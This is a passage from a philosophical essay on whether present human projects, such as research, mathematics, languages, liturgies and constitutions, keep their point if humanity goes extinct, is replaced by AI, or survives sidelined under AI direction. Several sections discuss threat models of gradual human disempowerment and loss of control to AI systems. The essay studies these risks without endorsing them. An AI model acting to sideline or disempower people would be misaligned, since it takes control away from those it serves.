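Trisel (2004) argues in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* that despair like Alvy's often begins with a wish to have one's work appreciated forever. People know this is impossible, but without noticing they turn the wish into a standard that any worthwhile effort must meet. Trisel's example is Tolstoy, who at one time judged his life by whether he was making progress, but later decided there was no reason to do anything because people would eventually forget whatever he did. Trisel thinks Tolstoy had only raised his standard and had not discovered that human effort was futile.

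Trisel imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father learns that humanity will end in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. The other people at the well are disgusted and pull her out. They think helping her is worthwhile if it will relieve her pain. The father makes helping her depend on how long humanity will last, which has nothing to do with why anyone would help.

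The example counts against a demand that everything last, but Scheffler had already exempted the relief of pain. Trisel goes further and says that, by a reasonable standard, it would not matter whether humanity lasts a long time. He compares hoping to leave an everlasting mark with trying to jump to the moon. Both goals are beyond human powers, so no one should be distressed at failing to reach them.

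But many future-oriented goals are modest. Trisel describes medical researchers who expect to die before they finish developing a vaccine. He says they may conclude that their efforts were wasteful if they don't believe their work will last long enough for others to complete it. These researchers need successors who will finish the job and people who will need the vaccine, but they don't need immortality. Trisel replies to some such goals that plenty of people alive today need help, and that it is odd to want people created so that one can help them. That is fair, but these researchers needn't want anyone created for that reason. They can expect, as nearly everyone does, that there will be later people.

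Trisel offers some consolation to those who still want their work to last. He says that achievements are events, and that nobody can undo an event. A painting will decay, but it will always be true that somebody painted it. But failures are just as permanent. If humanity ends before anyone cures the cancer, it will always be true that the researcher's work led to no cure.

### Whether it matters when the end comes

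Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that if humanity must end eventually, it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether it ends sooner or later. He does think people have good reasons to prefer a later end, though other considerations can outweigh them. On his account, people have these "generation-centred" reasons as members of a particular generation, not because the universe would be better if humanity lasted longer.

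In the model, each generation falls below the ceiling because humanity will end. With b at 0.9, these shortfalls total about 90 units whether humanity lasts another hundred generations or another million. Postponing the end shifts this loss to other people without reducing it. Each generation still has a reason to want the end postponed, since the generations closest to it bear most of the loss.

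Postponing humanity's end would also add generations whose own projects had value. Lenman doesn't think this makes a later end impersonally better, but many philosophers would disagree. Cholbi says that his own criticism of Scheffler also applies to Lenman, because someone with an impersonal outlook has at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues.

The economist Lester Thurow, whom Trisel quotes, took a more casual view. After another speaker at a symposium compared the earth's 4.5 billion years to a flight once around the world, Thurow said he didn't care whether man stayed on the plane for another eight feet or another three times around the earth. On that scale, eight feet is a little under 300 years, or about nine generations. With b at 0.5, people with nine generations after them have already reached 99.9 percent of the ceiling, so his indifference would make sense. With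 b at 0.9, they have reached only about 65 percent, so an end that soon would be worth worrying about.

Handfield describes a view on which storms and droughts give people reasons to act because they injure people and cause food shortages, but the possibility that the species will go extinct sooner or later gives them no further reason. This view overlooks the generations close to the end, because much of their work could lose its point even if no storm ever harmed them.

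### Which versions of the claim survive

The attitudinal thesis survives easily, because people's calm about an end billions of years away is compatible with despair about one that is close.

Humanity's eventual end doesn't defeat the evaluative thesis if the thesis is that many projects lose value without later people to benefit from them or carry them on, or that their value depends partly on the value of later projects. It does defeat the thesis in the form that all value comes from later value, or that nothing is worthwhile unless its effects last forever. A version that requires only the existence of later people avoids the regress but is too weak, as the Reset Event shows.

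The surviving versions are consistent with both James's despairing last generation and our own fairly cheerful one. But they don't determine how high b is, which is what Scheffler and his critics disagreed about.

### Whether a longer-lived AI civilization would help

Danaher recommended hardier successors partly as an answer to Johnston. If all value came from later value, such successors would not help, because even a civilization that lasted a trillion years would have a last generation. Only an endless civilization could escape the regress. John Barrow and Frank Tipler suggested in a 1986 book on cosmology, in a passage Trisel quotes, that intelligent machines might survive the extreme conditions near the end of the universe and carry on human values indefinitely.

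Trisel sees this as desperation. He says that people who program machines to applaud their writings are only clapping for themselves. His objection is strong against a machine that exists to praise us, but weaker against one that uses a human proof because it needs the result.

If the value of today's projects depends only partly on later ones, a few thousand more years of human history would give them nearly everything that the future could add. A billion years of AI civilization after that might be wonderful in itself, but it would hardly affect the point of today's laboratory work.

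AI successors could make a much bigger difference if human history were about to end. With b at 0.9, an infertile generation's projects have a value of 1 if no successors follow. Their value would be 8.9 if twenty generations of AI successors followed and counted as much as human ones. It would be about 5 if human projects depended on AI successors only half as strongly, so that b was 0.45 at the handover and 0.9 afterwards. Making the AI civilization endless would raise that value only to 5.5, whereas making its members full substitutes for human successors would raise it to 8.9, even if the civilization still lasted only twenty generations.

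These numbers shouldn't carry much weight. The model counts generations, and AI systems may not have any. A single system that ran for a million years would count as one generation, which seems wrong. But the comparison suggests that how well successors take up human projects matters more than how long those successors last.

Kauppinen writes about human generations, but his Reset Event is also relevant to AI successors. The descendants of the surviving babies are human, yet they inherit nothing from the cancer researcher. An AI civilization that extended her findings would be connected to her work in a way they are not, even if it had no patients to treat.

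## Which projects need people and which need only their results

The cancer researcher wants to make sick people well, so an AI civilization with no patients could finish her work without giving her what she wanted. She doesn't need human beings to find the cure, though. If AI systems found it tomorrow and doctors gave it to patients, she might be sorry to have missed the discovery, but it would be strange for her to wish that nobody had made it.

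Some projects need people to carry them out, such as a choir's singing at a weekly church service. If the choir's members learned that machines had sung the next ten years of services overnight, without a wrong note, in an empty church, the choir wouldn't be ten years ahead. The singers want to go on singing with and for other worshippers, which nobody can do for them in advance.

The same test works for many other projects. People developing a vaccine or making a dam safer would be glad to wake up and find the job done, because they are working for a result. It makes no sense to want a liturgy, a spoken language or a school of thought over with, because the point is for people to keep doing or understanding something. Scheffler's four kinds of threatened project include both sorts. Extinction would damage nearly all of them, but AI-run succession affects the two sorts very differently.

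### Results and the people who use them

A result like the cancer cure needs people to benefit from it but doesn't need people to produce it. The dam is slightly more complicated, because AI systems might maintain it for the electricity after the last person had died. The engineer's improvements would still hold back the water, but they would no longer save anyone from drowning.

People can benefit from a result without understanding it. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a mathematician, gives the example of MRI scans. Patients used to have to lie still in a metal tube for half an hour or more, which was virtually impossible for children without sedation. In the mid-2000s researchers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer scans, so the procedure now takes much less time. A child in the scanner benefits from this mathematics without knowing any of it. The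 mathematician doubts that today's AI systems could have invented it alone, but the child would benefit just as much if one had.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), argues that even discovery matters for what it brings about. He grew up thinking that discoveries were among the best things a life could contain, and he dreaded a world where machines would reach every truth first. He came to think that what matters is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the practical problem the knowledge solves. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If it turned out an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse.

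The example shows that being first in the whole universe doesn't matter much. But in the example Fleming still makes the discovery for himself, and AI systems might take that away too. Suppose the alien had radioed instructions to Fleming, who simply passed them on to a hospital. Just as many patients would live, and Fleming would have done something very good, but many people would feel that the real Fleming had something this one lacked. If they are right, making a discovery has some value apart from its consequences, though hardly enough to justify making patients wait for a human discoverer. Lederman says much the same about useful work in general. He thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it took away one's chance to be a hero.

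### What traditions preserve

Scheffler defines traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond the life of any one person or generation. A tradition usually has far more resources for this than an individual. People who join one can think of themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to others.

Scheffler says that communities of people have to sustain traditions, and that the custodians of a tradition hope for successors who share their values. AI systems would be very good at storing a tradition, but storage isn't enough to continue one, since an archive that kept every word and note of a liturgy still couldn't worship.

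Scheffler notes that some people contribute to a tradition, while others only take up an option it offers. A cantor who trains his replacement needs the liturgy to outlast him. A couple who marry by the old rite need it to exist on their wedding day and may not think about it again. So the cantor would lose more if humanity were ending.

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained in *After Virtue* (1981) what people get from taking part in a practice. He imagined bribing a bright seven-year-old to play chess, with some candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the candy, the child has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy the kinds of analysis and imagination that chess calls for, and then cheating would defeat the purpose of playing. MacIntyre called the candy an external good, because the child could get it in many other ways. The pleasures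 and skills of chess are internal goods, which people can get only by playing chess or a very similar game.

AI systems could supply any quantity of external goods, but they can't play chess for the child. Chess programs have been better than any human player for decades, yet, as Lederman points out, chess has never been more popular.

MacIntyre's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between results and practices. He counted medicine as a practice, and a surgeon surely finds internal goods in surgery, but she should still welcome a pill that made her operation unnecessary. A chess player has no similar reason to welcome a replacement for chess, since it is hard to imagine what result a pill could deliver in its place. Deciding which projects AI systems could take over without loss therefore requires asking whether people would be right to stop if the outcome were achieved without them,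 as well as whether they find the work rewarding.

Languages are practices by this test. Lederman describes the dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his in-laws live. Neighbouring villages have different words for chestnut-flour porridge. On the path from one village up to the summer pastures, every hundred yards or so has its own name, but young people now drive up, too fast to use the names. An AI system could learn all the names and pronounce them perfectly, but still nobody would be walking up the path and using them.

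He thinks people can reasonably grieve for these dialects. But the young don't wish that more people had to stay and speak them, and even the old don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. So a practice may be irreplaceable without justifying every sacrifice needed to keep it.

### Whether mathematics needs mathematicians

Research is harder to classify, because people want its results but also want to understand things. Mathematics is a good test case, since much of it has no practical use.

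In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and argued that proving theorems is not their main work. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, by which four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, which relied on a massive computer calculation, caused an outcry. Thurston thought people objected mainly because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, even though they knew that it was.

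Thurston also thought that much of this understanding exists only among people who work together. Specialists can often explain a new proof to one another in minutes, but the journal version takes up 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. A group can keep ideas alive for years even if its papers record them badly. Newcomers who learn from the papers tend to take them more literally, and the original ways of thinking fade. Thurston wrote of a field's technical idioms that "the language is not alive except to those who use it". The teacher of the endangered language could say the same. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a stronger remark of his, that mathematics exists only in a living community of mathematicians.

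If so, a library of correct proofs is not itself mathematics. Thurston added that younger mathematicians keep rediscovering insights for themselves. A lost way of thinking can therefore be recovered, but only if there are still people to rediscover it.

People now quote Thurston a lot, often out of context, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. He was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. The warning is fair when applied to informal methods, since less gifted people may need a full proof before they can trust an idea, but it doesn't give them a reason to be content with a proof that nobody understands.

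Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes closer to saying that finding the truth is enough. In the first of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding a luxury "in some sense". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen thinks people who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome machines that find more of them.

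Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they use. But if the truths are independent of us, the theorem was already true before the machine proved it. The proof can only let somebody know the theorem or do something with it. Nguyen speaks of truths that "we find useful". On his view, human discoverers are unnecessary, and perhaps human understanding is too, but human users still seem necessary.

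### What AI systems proved in 2026

This dispute became urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs faster than people could read them. In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with AI models. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying degrees of autonomy.

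On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When Gamburd wrote, not long afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

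In October OpenAI released 722 more papers, and CNA reports that it has already retracted some because of mistakes. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, which would take almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

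Of these figures, only First Proof's come from a test that mathematicians set. The rest appear to come from the companies or their employees. They count output, so they don't show what share of mathematical research AI systems now lead or how much those systems depend on people. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. According to Gamburd, the AI agents built on a strategy that mathematicians had developed.

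Gamburd doesn't object to mathematicians using machines. With the four-colour theorem, people devised the strategy and understood why checking nearly two thousand cases would settle the question. Even in the Navier–Stokes affair, two mathematicians who worked on related equations with AI assistance could explain their main ideas to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, in half an hour on the telephone. Gamburd worries about the proofs he expects to come next, which would be so long and tangled that nobody could follow one in a lifetime. Proof checkers give AI systems the same reward for a correct proof whether or not anyone can read it.

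### What mathematicians fear losing

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter of protest. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that one of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared getting proofs from AI to being airdropped on the summit of Everest. It replies that humanity can hardly be worse off for the extra knowledge.

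Both points seem right, because the process of doing a project and its result are valuable in different ways. Tao lists some benefits of the process in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. People who slowly work out a proof become experts, find new directions for research and record instructive dead ends. An efficient AI proof tends to leave all of this out.

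In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) tells a story that supports Tao, although he refused to sign. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand that part of mathematics much better years later. He had started with a case that Euler had solved two centuries before, so a problem can be worth attempting even if it has already been solved. But Gowers didn't know that Euler had solved it, and a child who could get the answer from a machine in seconds might never spend happy hours on the problem.

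Gowers declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians want different things from mathematics. Some treat problems as a means to understanding, while others want above all to solve them. He sees his own temperament as one of many and doesn't want to call any of them wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). AI systems threaten that motive more directly than the desire to understand, because a person can still understand a theorem after a machine has proved it.

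Someone has to make the proof intelligible first. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) says that OpenAI has supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but not yet a solution, which would need a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. That understanding may still come later, as it has before. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recalls that Niels Abel proved that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained the result through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. But Galois worked at a time when people still wanted to understand why a result was true.

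AI systems might also do the explaining. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) considers a system that proves new theorems and then produces textbooks, lectures and question sessions to teach them. The paper accepts that such a system could be useful, but argues that its proofs would have value only to the extent that they contributed to mathematicians' shared activity. This claim is too strong for proofs in general, since a proof that an MRI method works would be valuable to patients even if no mathematician found it stimulating. The claim is more plausible for the parts of mathematics that people pursue only to understand them.

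Even excellent AI teachers wouldn't satisfy everyone. Lederman thinks that understanding some truths is good for us even if someone else discovered them first, and he hopes that people in the future will value it. He finds little consolation in this, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He suspects that later generations will rightly see his attitude as outdated. He may well be right, but that doesn't help a mathematician who has that attitude now.

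But a faster machine in the future would not necessarily make her present work pointless. Lederman gives the example of William Shanks, a Victorian mathematician who spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers. Sixty years after his death, a machine could have made the table in a day. That is sad, but anyone who wanted the table during those sixty years needed Shanks.

### Projects that need both

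Many projects produce results and also need people to take part. A defendant wants the right verdict and may not mind whether a machine reaches it. But courts also give a community a way to argue about what its laws should mean, and people can't get this from a list of correct verdicts.

Raising a child is an even more mixed case. Lederman discusses a suggestion from Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* that parents who loved their children might hand them over to robots, which would be better teachers and never lose patience. If a well-raised child were the only aim, it would be selfish to refuse. Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is wrong, but he suggests that the small acts of help that fill family life may be worth doing ourselves even if robots would do them better. Most parents would probably say more strongly that they want their child to do well and also want to bring the child up themselves.

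People who care for a constitution want fair trials, secure rights and peaceful changes of government. They also want to keep governing themselves, under rules they can argue over and amend. Suppose AI systems ran a sidelined society under its old constitution and protected every right in it better than any court ever had. People might still vote, but their votes would settle nothing important, so they would have the constitution's protection but would no longer govern themselves.

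How much they would have lost depends on what they valued in it. Someone who had spent years in prison without trial might think the exchange well worth making. But a campaigner who had spent her life trying to get people to take part in politics would have seen her project fail, even though no one's rights had suffered.

### Seven projects in four futures

The table shows what seven projects would lose in each future, assuming AI systems are competent and don't try to harm the projects. "Nothing" in the first column means only that a project loses nothing because of who directs history. People can still fail or lose interest.

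| Project | Humans direct their history | Extinction | Replacement | Sidelined survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a cancer | Nothing | The patients | The patients | The researchers' role |
| Making a dam safer | Nothing | The people below it | The people below it | The engineers' role |
| Saving the African rhino | Nothing | Its human protectors | Its human protectors | The protectors' role |
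| Understanding mathematics | Nothing | All understanding | Human understanding | Most human discovery |
| Keeping a language alive | Nothing | All speakers | Human speakers | Perhaps little |
| Performing a liturgy | Nothing | All worshippers | Human worshippers | Little |
| Caring for a constitution | Nothing | Rights and self-government | Human rights and self-government | Self-government |

The table includes the rhino because it doesn't fit the usual pattern. Conservation aims at a result, but its beneficiaries here aren't human, so they could outlive us. If humanity died out quietly, the rhinos would lose both their protectors and their poachers, and might do well. A conservationist who saved a herd this year would still have achieved what she set out to do. Her project is at greater risk if AI replaces humanity, since AI systems might take the rhinos' land even without aiming to harm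 them.

The entry for mathematics under replacement records only the loss of human understanding. Somebody who thinks that finding the truth is enough will object to the entry, because AI systems could go on proving theorems. Whether something worthwhile would remain depends on whether those systems would understand their theorems or merely produce them, and checking a proof doesn't show which. Thurston's version of the project would be over either way, because he defined it as advancing human understanding.

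The entry for sidelined survival reads "most" discovery because people could still investigate questions that no AI system had examined. They would know that a machine could probably settle any of these questions within hours. Some would enjoy the work anyway, as people enjoy chess, but few could believe that anyone was waiting for their answers.

For the language, the disputed case is the one in which AI systems replace people. They might gossip and make up new words in the language for centuries, which would keep it more alive than any archive could. This could please a linguist who loves the language for its grammar. But the teacher took up her work so that a particular community would last, and that community would be gone.

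"Perhaps little" under sidelined survival may also look too optimistic. Although people don't need political power to speak a dialect at home, the dialects of Val Camonica are dying even without AI, because young people leave for better lives and those who stay no longer do the things the words describe. A comfortable population that relied on machines for everything might have even fewer occasions to use its grandparents' words.

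The liturgy is safer, since monks and nuns have long kept up their daily services with almost no say in where civilization was going, and many chose to live that way. If AI systems replaced people, the systems could recite the same words at the same hours. Some believers might accept this as worship if the systems could mean what they said, but the congregation that the cantor trained his successor to serve would no longer exist.

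## Whether it is enough that human beings survive under AI direction

If AI systems sidelined people instead of replacing them, the cantor would still have a congregation. People would go on having children, falling out with friends and attending festivals. Scheffler's collective afterlife would exist in the literal sense, since other human beings would live on after one's death. But he cared about it because he thought it gave present projects much of their point, and it may not do so if the people in it decide nothing important.

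### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of civilization even if no AI system seized power and each system did what its users asked. Much of the recent discussion of this future starts from their paper.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think people's votes and purchases may matter less than the fact that these systems have always needed human work. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen the systems run without it.

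In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages, and without wages they would have little influence over what firms produced. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make those jobs easier to automate.

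States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged them to educate people and give them political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might do the same, and an automated police force would never refuse an order. Elections could continue while AI systems advised politicians on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and explained what they meant.

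Ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most culture, such a belief could spread without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. If it is absolute, people struggle to afford food and energy in an economy that has no use for them. If it is only relative, which is close to sidelined survival, they may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this second case to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though the cultures are marginal within modern states, and accept that a similar position for human culture as a whole wouldn't obviously be bad in itself.

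But relative disempowerment could become absolute disempowerment. Suppose the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits. People then depend on a state that no longer depends on them, and they have little to bargain with if the payments shrink. The language teacher has reason to worry about this, because the grandchildren she is working for will need an income. Her worry is about safety, though, and would disappear if somebody could guarantee the payments. It is less clear whether anything would still be missing then.

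### Whether people would lose control in this way

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, objects that people would lose their wages but keep their property, so human owners would still collect the profits from AI labour. If AI systems earned wages, people could make so many copies of them that the wages fell to subsistence level, or governments could tax the wages heavily. Cultural products would still have to appeal to human customers, because humans would have the money.

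The author worries more that, because few people own much, power would go to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But the author finds it hard to see how they could all lose control too, unless the AI systems were misaligned. The author guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human without power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose control, but it offers most people little comfort.

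*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a kind of company for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but they doubt that it would still decide much.

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition and every feedback makes matters worse. People respond to what they think is coming, as bank customers do when they cause a collapse by rushing to withdraw their savings. Fear of being sidelined could therefore produce mass movements and major conflicts before AI systems were able to sideline anyone. That seems likely enough, but opposition can fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they reply that companies would use their growing wealth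 to influence policy and public opinion.

These disagreements are mostly about how likely it is that humans will survive but be sidelined. How that outcome would affect present projects is a separate question, which one can examine by supposing that it happens and that everyone stays comfortable.

### Humanity as a historical project

Scheffler's wording somewhat supports the view that survival isn't enough. In a passage quoted by NYU Law, he says that humanity "as an ongoing historical project" is the implicit frame of reference for most of our judgments about what matters. A project usually has somebody pursuing it. Generations of deer have lived in some forests for thousands of years, but we wouldn't call that a project. If AI systems made all the important decisions and discoveries, human generations might follow one another in much the same way.

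Scheffler was contrasting this project with extinction, so we can't tell from his phrase what he would say about people who live on without power. Such people would also have much more of a history than deer do. They could start religions, invent styles of music and carry on feuds between villages. Historians have written at length about provinces that had no influence over the empires they belonged to. Sidelined people would no longer make history on the largest scale, which matters a great deal to a diplomat negotiating a treaty between nations but very little to someone restoring the village organ.

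Johnston's list of demoralizing futures in Boston Review looks more threatening, because in one of them human beings survive as "fully pacified fodder" for hungry aliens. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar image for the worst economic outcome, comparing people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

But the aliens in Johnston's example also eat people, who have been made docile. Without those two features, a future in which people only lack control looks much less bleak. Human beings may still be running everything in his futures of crime families and reality shows, yet he finds those futures just as depressing. All three futures lack lives with much value in them. His argument therefore makes the meaning of present projects depend on whether future people would live well, which they might do without being in charge.

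Johnston eventually rejected even that requirement because it leads to a regress, but a weaker point still holds. Many people work so that later generations can have good lives, and their work would achieve less if those lives were comfortable but empty.

### People who never steered history

Most people who have ever lived had no say in where civilization was going. A woman farming in a fourteenth-century village couldn't influence the king, the plague or the price of wool. She could still bring up children, keep friends, pray, and celebrate the saints' days, and it would be absurd to call her life meaningless just because she had no power. Chin and colleagues mention a related argument about AI, that people can't lose control they never had.

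The best reason to think that survival might be enough is that family, friendship and worship don't require control of civilization, and most people today would count at least one of them among the things that matter most to them. Johnston thinks the effort to find a reasonable way of living together, like everyday joys, needs no future. People under AI direction would still have that work to do, since neighbours would go on quarrelling whoever ran the country. He also mentions helping people in distress, which might be harder if machines always reached them first.

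Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer. They accept that past societies often did terrible things to people, but point out that those societies still relied on human beings, including those who couldn't choose their rulers. This reliance gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that couldn't meet basic human needs.

Her family also needed her, because they would have gone hungry if she had stopped working. This probably mattered more to the meaning of her life than any power the peasantry had over the king. History has many examples of people who lived meaningful lives without power, but far fewer of people whom nobody needed for anything practical. The idle rich are one example, and some have lived very well while others have been miserable.

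Sidelined people could still need one another. A child might want her own father to read to her even if a machine read better, and a grieving friend might want company from someone who had also lost a parent. Being needed in these ways may be enough for a good life. But it would support fewer kinds of life than there are now, because people who aren't especially good at keeping others company can currently be needed for skilled work such as plumbing.

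### Belonging to a history that people made

A defender of human authorship might say that the villager took part in something larger, even though she never directed it, because human beings built the cathedrals and improved the plough, and she was a human being. If AI systems directed history, no human being could say the same about her own time.

Belonging to the species that directed history may not have been worth much. A Roman slave and his owner both belonged to the species that built the aqueducts, but the slave would surely have preferred a nonhuman master who let him go home. Similarly, if power ends up with a few human owners, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, humans would still direct history, but everyone else might feel no more part of it than if machines were in charge.

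Many people in the past believed that God or the gods, rather than human beings, directed history, and they didn't conclude that their own work was pointless. This counts against the view that meaning requires human authorship. However, believers usually thought that God cared what they did and had given them a part to play. People under AI direction might have no such part, even if the AI systems looked after them well.

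The reply is partly right. When human beings made history, people without power could sometimes take part. Peasants revolted, and the descendants of slaves became voters and legislators. Ordinary people also made large things together without intending to, such as their languages. So perhaps the villager benefited from living in a world where people like her could help make history, even if she never did, and didn't need human beings in general to be in charge.

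Permanent sidelining would end that possibility for everyone in matters AI systems controlled. It would damage present projects that aim to bring more people into public life, such as a campaign for voting rights or a school that prepares poor children to govern, but a grandfather teaching his granddaughter to fish would lose nothing. The Crow and other peoples who survived while outsiders took control of their affairs are a better guide than the villager to how much a community can lose this way.

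### Lives without necessary work

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which nobody has to work because machines supply everything people need and have already answered every scientific question. He suggested that games were what would make life there worth living. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could get the ball into the hole most easily by carrying it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she wants to play golf. Someone in the utopia who wanted to build a house or make a discovery would also have to ignore the easy way of getting it, and so would be playing a game.

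A person may enjoy an unnecessary task and still badly want it to be necessary. Suits's grasshopper has a troubling vision of how utopia might end, in which some of the utopians can't bear the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines, and that somebody needs to solve the old scientific problems again. Eventually they turn people against the machines and ban them.

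In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology can do practically anything that people would otherwise have to do for themselves. He thinks people there could still have more than games, including great pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves in order to have something to pursue. They could also take part in a culture with purposes they can't hand over to machines. For example, if I promised my grandmother that I would tend her grave, I would have to do it myself to keep the promise, even though a robot might keep the grave tidier.

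Bostrom assumes that humanity has solved its political problems as well as its practical ones, so he isn't defending a future in which people have lost their say. But his last suggestion still helps explain why a liturgy, a family recipe or an annual football match between two villages could keep its point when machines did everything better. It wouldn't explain how a project people pursue only for its result, such as developing a vaccine, could keep its point.

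Both books are about whether future people could live well. If they could, survival under AI direction would pass Johnston's test, and people now working for their benefit could be satisfied. Scheffler doubted that games would keep their appeal for people with nothing serious to rest from, though a last generation facing extinction would grieve in a way that comfortable utopians wouldn't. A composer today could hope that people with unlimited time would play her quartets more often and better than we do. A mathematician trying to be the first to prove a theorem could not hope for anything similar, because later people would know his kind of work only as a pastime.

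### Keeping some control, or a way back to it

Sidelined survival is an extreme case, since people might keep control of some things and lose it over others. Chin and colleagues stress that control has levels, and that losing it at a lower level doesn't always mean losing it at a higher one. They also summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three things AI systems could do to people. They could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People who are sidelined but comfortable may only be disenfranchised, which is why so many of their private projects would be safe.

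Suppose AI systems ran the economy and did the research, but people kept their schools, towns and courts. Most projects that depend on local institutions would then keep their meaning. The language teacher's successors could still decide what language the village school used. A lawyer now trying to make her city's courts fairer could expect people to build on her work. A diplomat or a climate campaigner would gain much less, because AI systems would make the decisions they care about.

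People might instead keep only the highest-level decisions, such as how much of the world to leave wild or whether to send probes to other stars, and let AI systems work out everything else. The climate campaigner's cause would then survive, because people would still have to argue about what they wanted, but the young mathematician who hoped to make discoveries would be no better off.

Partial control could also mean that a few people had all the control. This would preserve the meaning of their projects, and perhaps of the projects of anyone who only wanted a human being to be in charge, but not of the school that prepares poor children to govern.

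People might also let AI systems direct nearly everything while keeping a realistic way to take the decisions back. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this requires effective rather than merely formal decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The work of anyone now caring for a constitution would then keep its meaning, since later citizens could still use the constitution to change who governed them.

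A right to take back control from AI might also give some endangered kinds of work a new purpose. Nobody can take over a power grid or a health service without knowing how it works, so society would have to keep training engineers and doctors. It would also need mathematicians who could follow at least some of what the machines proved. Their teachers would have a reason to teach even if their pupils never discovered anything. But a right that nobody has used for two hundred years may exist only in theory, and people might find it hard to take the training seriously. Armies face a similar problem during a long peace, though they have found ways to cope with it.

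### Choosing to hand over control

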